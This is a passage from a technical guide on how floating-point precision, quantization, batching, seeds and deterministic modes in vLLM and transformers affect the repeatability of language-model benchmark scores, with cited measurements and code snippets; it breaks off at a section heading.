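The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. On the six A100 set-ups, R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems (36.7% to 53.3%) in BF16, and 13 every time in FP32. The L40S set-ups varied more, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points compared with 5.4 on the A100.

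The abstract's other main figure, a difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length, is also a standard deviation. The researchers calculated it for each AIME question over the twelve set-ups, then averaged across questions. For R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the average was 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. One greedy BF16 run is therefore not enough to support a claim that a method shortens a model's reasoning by a few thousand tokens.

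The effect on scores is exaggerated on AIME'24 because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's BF16 scores on the A100 stayed between 85.4% and 88.6%. The outputs varied much more than those scores suggest. For 99.6% of the questions in BF16, at least one of the twelve set-ups gave a different output. The share was 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32 (the paper's main text gives 2.2%). On average, the outputs first differed at about token 65 in BF16, token 395 in FP16 and token 1,826 in FP32.

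FP32 does not guarantee identical text. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of R1 Distill Qwen 7B's FP32 outputs still differed somewhere, though the standard deviation of the score was only 0.42 points.

FP16 clearly helped the two models that don't reason at length. Results for the reasoning models were mixed, and R1 Distill Llama 8B's AIME score varied more in FP16 than in BF16. Its outputs diverged later in FP16, but they had tens of thousands of tokens in which to diverge.

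No single hardware setting explains the variation. Using four GPUs instead of two usually made the token probabilities less stable on the L40S, but often not on the A100. Smaller batches also made the probabilities slightly less stable. The researchers suggest that smaller batches accumulate more error because they need more sequential steps, but they didn't test this. The scores showed no clear pattern with the number of GPUs or the batch size.

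This makes small gaps between engines hard to interpret. All twelve set-ups used vLLM, so a comparison of vLLM with transformers on 30 questions, in BF16 and with one greedy run per engine, could show a gap of five or ten points that the choice of engine did not cause.

### Repeatable scores and better scores

Higher precision makes a score more repeatable, but there is little sign that it makes the model more capable. Yuan and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per AIME question at a temperature of 0.7 on the six A100 set-ups. R1 Distill Qwen 7B's average score stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in BF16, 54.1% and 55.5% in FP16, and 53.4% and 55.6% in FP32. With that many samples, the format made no visible difference to the average or its stability.

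The researchers argue that BF16 also adds variation when the evaluator samples answers, so more runs are needed for the same confidence. Their results support this with 16 answers per question, where the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, the order reversed to 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, probably because of ordinary sampling noise.

The greedy FP32 score was 43.3% in all six set-ups, about 11 points below the sampled averages. Greedy decoding produces one answer per question, and FP32 makes that answer repeatable, but it may not be typical of the model. This supports the earlier advice to sample several answers per question for a reasoning model's headline score, even in BF16. Yuan and colleagues also recommend this when enough computing power is available, along with reporting the mean score, average answer length and error bars.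 They recommend FP32 only for evaluators who report a single greedy run.

### What FP32 costs

An FP32 weight takes four bytes and a 16-bit weight takes two. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 GB for its weights in FP32 and 16 GB in BF16. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 120 GB in FP32 and 60 GB in BF16, so its weights fit on one 80 GB GPU in BF16 but need at least two in FP32. The KV cache also doubles in size. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16 overall.

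Their proposed remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before multiplying by them. All the arithmetic is then done in FP32, but only one layer's weights are held in FP32 at a time. In tests with R1 Distill Qwen 7B on the A100, LayerCast gave the same AIME score as FP32 on every set-up. On MATH500 the standard deviation was 0.11 points, compared with 0.13 in FP32 and 1.14 in BF16.

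LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, but more than BF16 needs. The paper gives no timings for it, but it is unlikely to match BF16's speed because the conversions add work and the multiplications are still in FP32. The researchers released it as a patch to vLLM, so an evaluator has to check that it works with the vLLM version in use.

FP32 is more practical as a diagnostic test on a few dozen questions. In the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user found that switching to FP32 made the differences between vLLM and transformers almost negligible, although vLLM ran slowly. If a gap between the engines disappears in FP32, rounding probably caused it. If the gap stays the same, the prompt, the decoding settings or a bug is a more likely cause.

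This test needs real FP32 arithmetic. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch can do FP32 multiplications in TF32, a faster mode that keeps only 10 mantissa bits, the same number as FP16. `torch.get_float32_matmul_precision()` should return "highest" in the process that runs the model.

### BF16 against FP16

BF16 and FP16 take the same memory and run at similar speeds, but switching between them can change a model's outputs. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both formats on the same GPU, with greedy decoding and one question at a time. Repeated runs in one format gave identical outputs, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and benchmark.

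Much of this didn't show in the scores. Qwen2.5 3B got 27 of 100 GSM8K questions right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it got nine questions right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. These prompts didn't use the chat template, which partly explains the low scores. With its own chat template, Llama 3.2 3B scored 66% in both formats, and only 2% of the questions changed between right and wrong. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 74% of Qwen2.5 3B's programs differed between the formats, but 98% of them got the same test result.

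Du and colleagues also worked out when a token changes. Let z(v) be a token's logit in one format and Δ(v) the amount by which it shifts in the other. Token b overtakes the leading token a if

Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b).

For the two tokens to swap order, their logit shifts have to differ by more than the original gap. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a typical shift was about 0.026. Shifts of that size can't close the gap of 0.5 in the ducks problem, where "9" had a logit of 10.0 and "8" had 9.5, but they could easily close a gap of 0.02.

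The measurements fit this account. The formats disagreed on 59 GSM8K prompts and agreed on 41, and the two groups differed in the gap between the top two logits. On 30 of the 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 where the outputs split, while the median gap on the 41 was close to 6. The errors that built up inside TinyLlama were no larger on the 59 than on the 41.

The researchers tested whether longer answers disagree more often, using 50 MATH500 problems with outputs about three times as long as on GSM8K. Agreement hardly changed. It was 44% for TinyLlama, against 41% on GSM8K, and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B, against 31%. This is only a rough check because the benchmarks differ in more than length, but it suggests that most outputs that diverge do so early.

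FP16 outputs matched FP32 outputs much more often than BF16 outputs did. TinyLlama's outputs matched on 90% of the GSM8K prompts with FP16 and 42% with BF16. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 82% and 23%.

The risk with FP16 is its small range. A value above 65,504 overflows to infinity, and further arithmetic can turn it into NaN ("not a number"), which ruins the output. Du and colleagues saw NaNs inside several Qwen models in FP16, including R1 Distill Qwen 7B. Yet Yuan and colleagues got normal FP16 scores from the same model in vLLM (about 90% on MATH500 with sampling), and Pape and colleagues used FP16 throughout their engine comparison. The problem may therefore depend on the software as well as the model. Before a full FP16 run, it's worth running a few long prompts in both formats and checking for gibberish, empty answers or a sharp drop in the score.

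### Recomputing only the output layer

The output layer, often called `lm_head` in code, is the last step of the forward pass and turns the model's internal state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Du and colleagues found that a correction to this layer that takes little compute can undo many of the differences between BF16 and FP16. Whenever the top two logits are less than 0.001 apart, their method recalculates the layer in FP32 and chooses the token from the new logits.

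For typical logits, a threshold of 0.001 picks out exact ties. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart in BF16 and 0.0078 apart in FP16, so two logits in that range that differ by less than 0.001 must be equal. The recalculation recovers the difference that rounding had erased. It was needed at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time.

The table shows the share of 100 GSM8K prompts for which the BF16 and FP16 outputs matched exactly on an NVIDIA A10G GPU.

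| Model | Without the correction | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 41% | 63% | 22 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 34% | 44% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 59% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 21% | 3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The headline gain of 22 to 36 points comes from the two small Llama-family models in the first two rows. The gain also depends on the GPU. TinyLlama gained 12 points on an A100, while Qwen2.5 3B gained 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4.

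The method can't repair differences that arose earlier in the model. Of TinyLlama's 59 mismatched prompts, 30 had a tie at the output layer, and the correction fixed 22 of those 30. On the other 29, the internal states had already diverged so much that each format ranked a different token first by a clear margin. The method didn't help R1 Distill Qwen 7B because its outputs diverged within the first few tokens and FP16 had made its internal values unstable.

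Batching also removes the benefit. In a separate test with TinyLlama, the gain was 17 points with one question at a time, 7 with batches of two or four, and zero with batches of eight. A vLLM server running a benchmark usually processes far more than eight requests together. For such a run, changing the output layer is not a complete solution. Batch-invariant kernels, which keep a request's arithmetic the same whatever else is in the batch, address the cause more directly.

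vLLM has since added a related feature. According to vLLM, version 0.26.0 supports an FP32 output layer for text-generation models through a setting named `head_dtype`, which the release notes credit with "improving accuracy for generation heads". It has no threshold, so the closest test is one in which Du and colleagues recalculated the output layer at every step. TinyLlama's agreement on GSM8K then rose from 41% to 60%, almost as much as with the threshold. Their version took about 2.5 times as long as normal decoding, but it converted the layer's weights again for each token, and vLLM's built-in version may be much cheaper.

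None of these sources measures whether `head_dtype` brings vLLM's results closer to those of transformers. It should reduce exact ties, but if only vLLM uses it, the two engines run their output layers in different formats. An evaluator who uses it for a comparison should also run the output layer in FP32 in transformers.

The same vLLM release also stops converting the logits to FP32 in the sampler, a change listed among the performance improvements. Converting a number to a wider format doesn't change its value, so this can't affect a plain greedy choice. But dividing by the temperature or applying a repetition penalty may now round differently, which is one more reason not to change vLLM versions during a comparison.

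### Defaults that change the format

If the evaluator doesn't specify a format, the engine selects one automatically. The table shows the result for an ordinary checkpoint (the set of weight files in a model's repository).

| Format of the checkpoint | vLLM, `--dtype auto` (the default) | transformers 4, no format set | transformers 5, no format set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP16 | FP32 | FP32 |
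| FP16 | FP16 | FP32 | FP16 |
| BF16 | BF16 | FP32 | BF16 |

The vLLM column follows vLLM's description of the option. In transformers 4, PyTorch normally creates the weights in FP32 unless the user names a format or asks for "auto", according to older Hugging Face documentation. The *Transformers v5 release notes* list the switch to "auto" as the default under changes "with lesser impact". That is true for most users, but the change matters when comparing scores. The new default arrived in the second release candidate for version 5, so runs on the first release candidate still used FP32 by default.

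If a script loads a BF16 model without setting a format, transformers 4 runs it in FP32 and transformers 5 runs it in BF16. A comparison with vLLM under transformers 4 was therefore a comparison of FP32 with BF16. After the upgrade, the transformers score may change even though the weights, prompts and decoding settings are the same, and it may move closer to the vLLM score or further from it. The clearest sign of the change is that the model needs about half as much memory.

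With an FP32 checkpoint, the mismatch is reversed. Transformers 5 keeps the weights in FP32, while vLLM converts them to FP16, which shortens the mantissa from 23 bits to 10 and risks overflow. Rounding the weights affects the outputs even if all later arithmetic is more precise. When Du and colleagues stored TinyLlama's weights in BF16 for one run and FP16 for the other, but calculated in FP32 both times, 12% of the GSM8K outputs differed.

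Vision-language models need an extra check. According to vLLM's *Supported Models*, `dtype="auto"` loads the whole model in the format named in its configuration. If the developers saved the image-processing part in another format, vLLM converts it, but transformers may not.

Setting the format explicitly avoids all of these cases:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
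from vllm import LLM

# MODEL and COMMIT are set beforehand; load one engine at a time
llm = LLM(model=MODEL, revision=COMMIT, dtype="bfloat16")

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    MODEL, revision=COMMIT, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
print(model.dtype)
```

Older versions of transformers call the argument `torch_dtype`. For a server, the option is `--dtype bfloat16`. The abbreviations are easy to misread, because in vLLM "half" means FP16 and "float" means FP32. A harness may also pass its own format, so the evaluator should check the value the engine reports after loading, which vLLM prints in the start-up log.

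### Quantized weights are a different model

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in eight bits or fewer. Four formats are common.

- INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a scale factor that converts them back to approximate weights.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. The usual version has three mantissa bits, so its steps between 16 and 32 are 2 wide.
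- MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor.
- NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format, with blocks of 16 numbers and a more precise scale factor for each.

A 4-bit number in the last two formats can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. If a block's scale factor is 1/64, a weight of 0.036 divided by that factor is 2.3, which is rounded to 2 and decoded as 0.031. A weight of 0.041 becomes 2.6, which is rounded to 3 and decoded as 0.047. The gap between the two weights has tripled. Running the model in FP32 afterwards can't restore the original values.

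The person who quantizes a model also has to decide which layers to leave unquantized, how to set the scale factors and whether to tune them on sample text. Two 4-bit versions of one model can therefore have different weights. For an evaluation, each is a separate model with its own repository, revision and score, and a result for the BF16 version doesn't apply to it.

When Du and colleagues converted all of TinyLlama's linear layers to FP8, only 10% of its GSM8K outputs matched those in BF16, compared with 41% between FP16 and BF16. Recalculating the output layer in FP32 raised the match by one percentage point, because the errors had accumulated throughout the model. When only the output layer was in FP8, the same recalculation with a larger threshold of 0.25 restored a 100% match.

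A low match rate doesn't mean a low score, because a quantized model can write different text and still get just as many answers right. The FP8 tests didn't measure accuracy, so they don't show whether quantization changes the score. The only way to find out is to run the original and quantized versions on the same engine, with the same prompts and settings. If the quantized version runs in vLLM and the original in transformers, a difference in score could come from the quantization or the engine.

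Evaluators can run a quantized model without asking for one. If `--quantization` isn't set, vLLM applies any `quantization_config` it finds in the model's configuration file. Adding `--dtype bfloat16` doesn't turn quantization off, since that option sets the format only of weights that aren't quantized. vLLM has a separate setting for the KV cache format, so a run can combine BF16 weights with an 8-bit cache.

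Scripts for transformers may need changes too, because version 5 no longer supports the arguments `load_in_4bit` and `load_in_8bit`. Hugging Face tells users to pass a `quantization_config` instead. An updated script should use the same quantization method as the old one, not just the same number of bits.

Some models are originally released in quantized form. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4. A BF16 copy of a gpt-oss model is a conversion, so the evaluator should treat the MXFP4 release as the reference.

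### Which precision to use

The default should be the format the developers released the weights in, set explicitly and identically in both engines. For most models this is BF16, which most users run and which needs no conversion. The instability it causes is manageable if the evaluator samples several answers per question or uses a benchmark with many hundreds of questions.

There are four good reasons to choose something else:

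- To reproduce a published score, use the published format, even if it is quantized.
- To judge a system before deployment, use the format it will run in.
- To report a single greedy run on a small benchmark, or to find out whether rounding explains a gap between engines, use FP32 if the model fits in memory.
- If FP32 is too expensive for a greedy comparison, use FP16, provided that a trial run shows no overflow. Converting BF16 weights to FP16 keeps all their digits, except for values outside FP16's range, and the extra mantissa bits make the calculations more precise.

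As with engines, a higher score is not a good reason to choose a format. Du and colleagues scored three models in both formats on GSM8K. Each model's two scores differed by one to four questions out of 100, and neither format scored consistently higher.

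## Making a run repeatable: batching, seeds and deterministic modes

An engine that does the same arithmetic in the same order makes the same rounding errors and produces the same text, so rounding alone doesn't make a run unrepeatable. But on a busy vLLM server, the order changes depending on which other requests the GPU is processing. vLLM has a mode that removes this dependence, but it is slow, it doesn't fully work for every model, and it doesn't make vLLM's outputs match those of transformers.

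### Why a repeated greedy request can change

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch contains only one row, the kernel splits it between two of the GPU's processors to keep both busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the results. If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work without splitting, so the kernel gives each row to a single processor, which adds it up from left to right. The order of addition for the same row therefore changes from (a + b) + (c + d) to ((a + b) + c) + d.

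Summing 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16 gives 258 with the split and 256 without it. The differences in real kernels are usually much smaller, but they can still reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal logits.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects a benchmark by running GSM8K with greedy decoding in SGLang's standard mode at three loads, changing nothing else.

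| | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 8 questions at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Score with 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Score with all 1,319 at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |
| Questions whose text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Questions whose final answer changed | 33 | 16 |

The load changed the text of 60% of Qwen's answers, but the scores stayed within 0.3 points because most final answers stayed the same, and the number that became correct nearly offset the number that became wrong. On a large benchmark with short answers, batching therefore has little effect on the score, but it is a serious problem for anyone who has to regenerate a particular answer.

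### The case against random thread timing

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues against the popular explanation that GPU parallelism makes runs differ. According to that explanation, thousands of threads add numbers at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Willison (2025), in a blog post about the article with the same title, found He's argument convincing and admitted to having believed the popular explanation "like many others".

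Horace He multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. Thread timing affects a sum only if the kernel uses atomic adds, in which each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. According to He, a language model's forward pass usually contains none, because modern kernels combine partial sums in a fixed order. A server that receives identical batches will therefore repeat its outputs exactly.

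But when Horace He multiplied one row of a matrix alone and then as part of a 2,048-row matrix, the two results for that row differed. Each result was repeatable, and the two calculations differed only in batch size. Users of a shared server can't control how many other requests it receives, so the output looks random to them.

He then asked Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

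This is strong evidence about vLLM's usual forward pass, but thread timing still matters in some places, such as LMDeploy's tie-breaking. vLLM's normal code for LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) uses atomic adds, so an evaluator who tests an adapter may see variation even with identical batches.

### Making the kernels batch-invariant

Many operations in a forward pass treat each number separately, so the batch can't affect them. He identifies three others that add up many numbers and need special kernels.

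Normalization rescales each token's vector, and the usual form, RMSNorm, adds up the squares of the vector's entries. A batch-invariant kernel always gives each vector to one processor. This leaves some processors idle when the batch is small, but the calculation is short.

In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a long sum. With a small batch, a fast kernel splits each sum between processors or switches to a GPU instruction that adds in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same configuration for every batch size. Horace He's was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

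Attention is harder because its sums cover all the earlier tokens and grow with the text. During decode, each request contributes only one new token, so the kernel often has to split these sums to keep the GPU busy. A standard kernel calculates how many parts it needs and divides the tokens evenly. For 1,000 tokens, it might use four parts of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. Horace He's solution is to fix the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

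### Other places where the order changes

Engines often process a long prompt in several chunks, and where they cut it can depend on other requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per step. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention processes the second prompt in parts of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into that prompt's second part, and a first prompt of a different length would move it. SGLang's deterministic mode moves the cut back to a multiple of 2,048.

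Prefix caching creates a similar boundary between stored and new tokens. Suppose the cache holds 80 tokens, the request adds 48 and the kernel works in blocks of 32. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four, so the sums are grouped differently. Horace He avoids this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always processes one continuous sequence.

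Sending the same question twice isn't an exact repeat, even on an idle server, because the server may reuse cached work on the prompt for the second request. vLLM's documentation also lists speculative decoding, in which the engine checks several guessed tokens at once, as a cause of variation.

Running a model on several GPUs adds another source of variation. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts together. Engines choose the all-reduce method partly by the amount of data, which depends on the batch. Changing the number of GPUs also changes the sums, so this number should stay fixed. According to the release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0*, that version changed the default all-reduce method on NVIDIA GPUs, so upgrading can also change a multi-GPU run.

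### The settings in vLLM

vLLM doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page gives two ways to get them.

| Setting | Where it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0` | Offline scripts only | Makes the engine schedule requests in the same way each time |
| `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | Offline scripts and servers | Makes the output independent of the scheduling |

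With either setting, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

By default, the engine runs in a separate process from the script, so requests can reach it at slightly different times. Turning multiprocessing off puts both in one process. This keeps the fast kernels, but it makes runs repeatable only if the script submits the same prompts in the same order with the same settings. If a run crashes and the evaluator resumes it with only the unanswered questions, the batches will be different. Calling `generate` twice in one script isn't a reliable test of repeatability, because the second call can use the cache from the first.

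Batch invariance is the better choice for partial reruns and the only choice for a server. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page for version 0.11.1 ruled out repeatable serving because it was "almost impossible" to make online scheduling deterministic. Scheduling is still unpredictable, but with batch-invariant kernels it no longer has to be the same in each run for the results to repeat.

The mode is in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page. It supports NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation onwards), three families of AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs with the Triton attention kernels. An earlier version of the page required capability 9.0, which excluded the A100. When a model runs across several GPUs, the mode fixes the order of the all-reduce, but it so far covers only models whose all-reduce sizes are multiples of 16 bytes. All the models that vLLM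 has tested meet this condition.

vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and 3.2, many sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Others may work, but an independent test by Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, shows why the list matters. They compared complete sets of logits in vLLM 0.28.0, bit for bit, under four kinds of change. The table gives the number of matching pairs. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list.

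| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B, standard | Llama 3.1 8B, invariant | Gemma 3 4B, standard | Gemma 3 4B, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 242 of 296 |
| Prompt chunks | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Prefill or decode | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 |
| Cached prefix | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

The invariant columns show results with the Triton attention kernels. With FlashAttention 3, another set of attention kernels, Llama still matched every time, but Gemma matched less often. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby tokens, and how FlashAttention 3 handles those layers depends partly on the longest sequence in the batch. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change a token, so Gemma's text may repeat more often than the table suggests. vLLM raised no error in these tests, so an evaluator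 with an untested model should send a few dozen prompts one at a time, then all together, and compare the token IDs.

Quantized models need the same check. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *Why nemotron 3 NVFP4 models are not deterministic using vLLM?*, a user reported that Nemotron 3 Nano in the 4-bit NVFP4 format gave different outputs when sent the same prompt twice in a row. The user had turned on both settings in vLLM 0.20.0 and used temperature 0, a fixed seed and one request at a time. The FP8 version gave identical outputs.

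Coarse rounding gives the same result every time if the inputs and the order are the same, so NVFP4's low precision, which one reply blamed, is an unconvincing explanation. Other requests weren't the cause, since the server processed only one at a time. A cached prompt or a kernel that depends on thread timing could explain the report. Restarting the server before each attempt would help distinguish them, because the cache would then start empty. None of the tested models uses NVFP4, and vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of planned work, puts NVFP4 support under "nice to have".

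### What the deterministic modes cost

In He's first test, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with Qwen3 8B. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is still 62% longer than the normal run. SGLang built its own deterministic mode on the same kernels, which evaluators can turn on with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% with SGLang's two faster attention options. SGLang's test used a different workload, with prompts and answers of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so the 62% and 34% figures aren't directly comparable.

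More recent measurements are less encouraging. Xin and colleagues tested vLLM 0.26.0 and a 2026 version of SGLang on four H100 GPUs. Each output token took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long as normal in vLLM's deterministic mode and 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where slower kernels also make requests queue. On GSM8K with 8 or 64 questions at a time, SGLang's mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as normal. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time for a single decode step with 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, mostly because of matrix multiplication.

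vLLM has improved its kernels since these tests. Version 0.29.0 made some of them about three times as fast on two types of GPU and cut total response time in the mode by 33.6% on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Timing the mode on 50 questions is a better guide to the cost of a full run than any of these figures.

Some research systems use faster methods. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which kernel the engine uses. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every decode batch to the same size.

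Few evaluations need deterministic mode for every run. It is most useful for tracing a fault, testing whether an upgrade changed the outputs, and publishing a greedy result that others with the same set-up should be able to regenerate. When the score is an average over many sampled answers, the computing time is usually better spent on more samples.

### Repeatable runs in transformers

With the `generate` function in transformers, the script controls which prompts run together. If it uses the same questions, order and batch size each time, the kernels receive inputs of the same shape. Automatic batch sizing in a harness can change these shapes between runs, because the batch size may depend on free GPU memory. `generate_batch` can also change them, because it uses continuous batching.

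In a fixed batch, the script also pads the shorter prompts on the left with masked filler tokens so that all prompts have the same length. This padding has no effect in exact arithmetic, but it changes the shape of the calculation, which can change the rounding. A fault in the masking or position numbering can change the outputs much more. A user's bug report, *MAJOR issues with parallel generation and left-padding*, describes changed outputs from Gemma 4. Its script first varies the padding with only one prompt in the batch, which separates the effect of padding from that of batching. Running one question at a time without padding avoids both effects and is the best reference when time allows.

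PyTorch has its own deterministic settings, which go at the start of the script:

```python
import os
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"

import torch
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)
```

PyTorch's deterministic settings make it use operations that give the same result for the same input, and raise an error where no such operation is available. With `warn_only=True`, it prints a warning instead. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for the reinforcement-learning library verl, puts the typical loss of throughput at 10 to 30% with the library's full set of deterministic options. The PyTorch settings don't provide batch invariance, so a question can still get a different answer in a different batch.

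### Seeds

vLLM's global seed, which determines the random numbers used for sampling, defaults to 0. If an evaluator runs the same offline script five times at temperature 0.6, every run therefore starts from the same random state. The five scores may be identical or nearly so, even if independent runs would typically differ by three points. On a server, requests arrive in varying order, so the draws repeat less exactly.

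Transformers normally starts from a new random state each time unless the script sets a seed. Restarting each library five times can therefore make vLLM look much more consistent than transformers, when the only difference is the default seed.

Repeating requests inside one vLLM session doesn't have this problem, as long as they have no seeds of their own. But if a harness sends `seed=42` with every request, all five answers to a question use the same random numbers. The simplest solution is to give every combination of question and repeat its own seed:

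```python
import os
os.environ["VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT"] = "1"   # optional, for exact repeats

from vllm import LLM, SamplingParams

# MODEL, COMMIT, prompts and save are set beforehand
llm = LLM(model=MODEL, revision=COMMIT, dtype="bfloat16", seed=0)

for repeat in range(5):
    seeds = [100_000 * repeat + i for i in range(len(prompts))]
    params = [SamplingParams(temperature=0.6, top_p=0.95, top_k=20,
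                             min_p=0.0, repetition_penalty=1.0,
                             max_tokens=32768, seed=s) for s in seeds]
    for s, output in zip(seeds, llm.generate(prompts, params)):
        save(repeat=repeat, seed=s, output=output)
```

Saving the seed beside each answer lets the evaluator regenerate that answer without rerunning the others. Without batch invariance, the same seed can still give different text, because small changes in the probabilities can change which token a random number selects. In transformers, the evaluator can set the seed with `torch.manual_seed` before each call to `generate`, but all the prompts in a batch draw from the same sequence of random numbers, so the batch has to stay the same too.

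Other requests in the batch can also change a seeded request's output. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but not when every request sampled with temperature alone. The release notes for vLLM 0.29.0 list a fix for seeds in batches that mix seeded and unseeded requests. During a sampled run, it is safest to seed every request, use the same sampling settings throughout and keep other users off the server.

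If an offline script turns multiprocessing off, creating the `LLM` object resets the script's own random state, including that of Python's `random` module and NumPy. If the script later shuffles the options of a multiple-choice test, the order will depend on vLLM's seed, not on one that the script set earlier. Using a separate generator for the shuffle, such as `random.Random(7)`, keeps the order independent of vLLM's seed.

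### Why vLLM and transformers still differ

A deterministic mode makes results repeatable within one engine. vLLM and transformers can still give different results because they use different kernels, and each can add numbers in its own fixed order. Using the same seed in both doesn't help, since they use different sampling code to turn random numbers into tokens.

Xin and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch between SGLang and transformers while training Llama 3.1 8B. They generated text in SGLang's deterministic mode, then recalculated each token's log-probability in transformers with batch-invariant operations. Only 9.9% to 63.9% of the values matched exactly. When they used the same kernels and settings in both programs, every value matched. Matching log-probabilities exactly is a much stricter test than choosing the same token, but the result shows that two batch-invariant programs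 can still do different arithmetic.

Repeatability also does not show that the output is right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. Similarly, a doubled BOS token will lower the score by the same amount in every deterministic run.

A fixed score is also no better an estimate of the model's ability. In the GSM8K test, Qwen3 30B scored 93.63% at every load in SGLang's deterministic mode, one to five fewer correct answers than in its three standard-mode runs. Deterministic runs do make it easier to compare engines. If vLLM and transformers disagree on a question, they will disagree at the same token next time, so the evaluator can reproduce the difference and investigate it.

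## Checking that two set-ups agree before the full run

A test on about 100 prompts can show whether vLLM and transformers are running a model in the same way before the evaluator pays for thousands of answers. It has five steps:

1. Compare the token IDs of the prompts.
2. Compare the decoding settings that each engine is using.
3. Score the same fixed text in both engines and compare the log-probabilities.
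4. Generate greedy answers and find where they first differ.
5. Compare the lengths of the answers, the reasons they stopped and the final answers that the harness extracts.

Checking in this order saves work because an early fault affects everything after it. A doubled BOS token, for example, changes the log-probabilities, the text and the final answers. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have to search the whole inference stack for the cause.

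The prompts should come from the benchmark and include its longest ones. At first, vLLM should process them one at a time, because batching adds its own differences. Generating 100 answers of 512 tokens takes about 70 minutes in transformers and seven in vLLM, at the speeds Pape and colleagues measured for Qwen3 30B. Reasoning models often need more than 512 tokens to reach an answer, so the last step needs a few prompts whose answers can run to the full length limit.

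A test on a hundred prompts will reveal a fault that affects most requests, but it has a 37% chance of missing one that affects 1% of them.

### Prompts and settings

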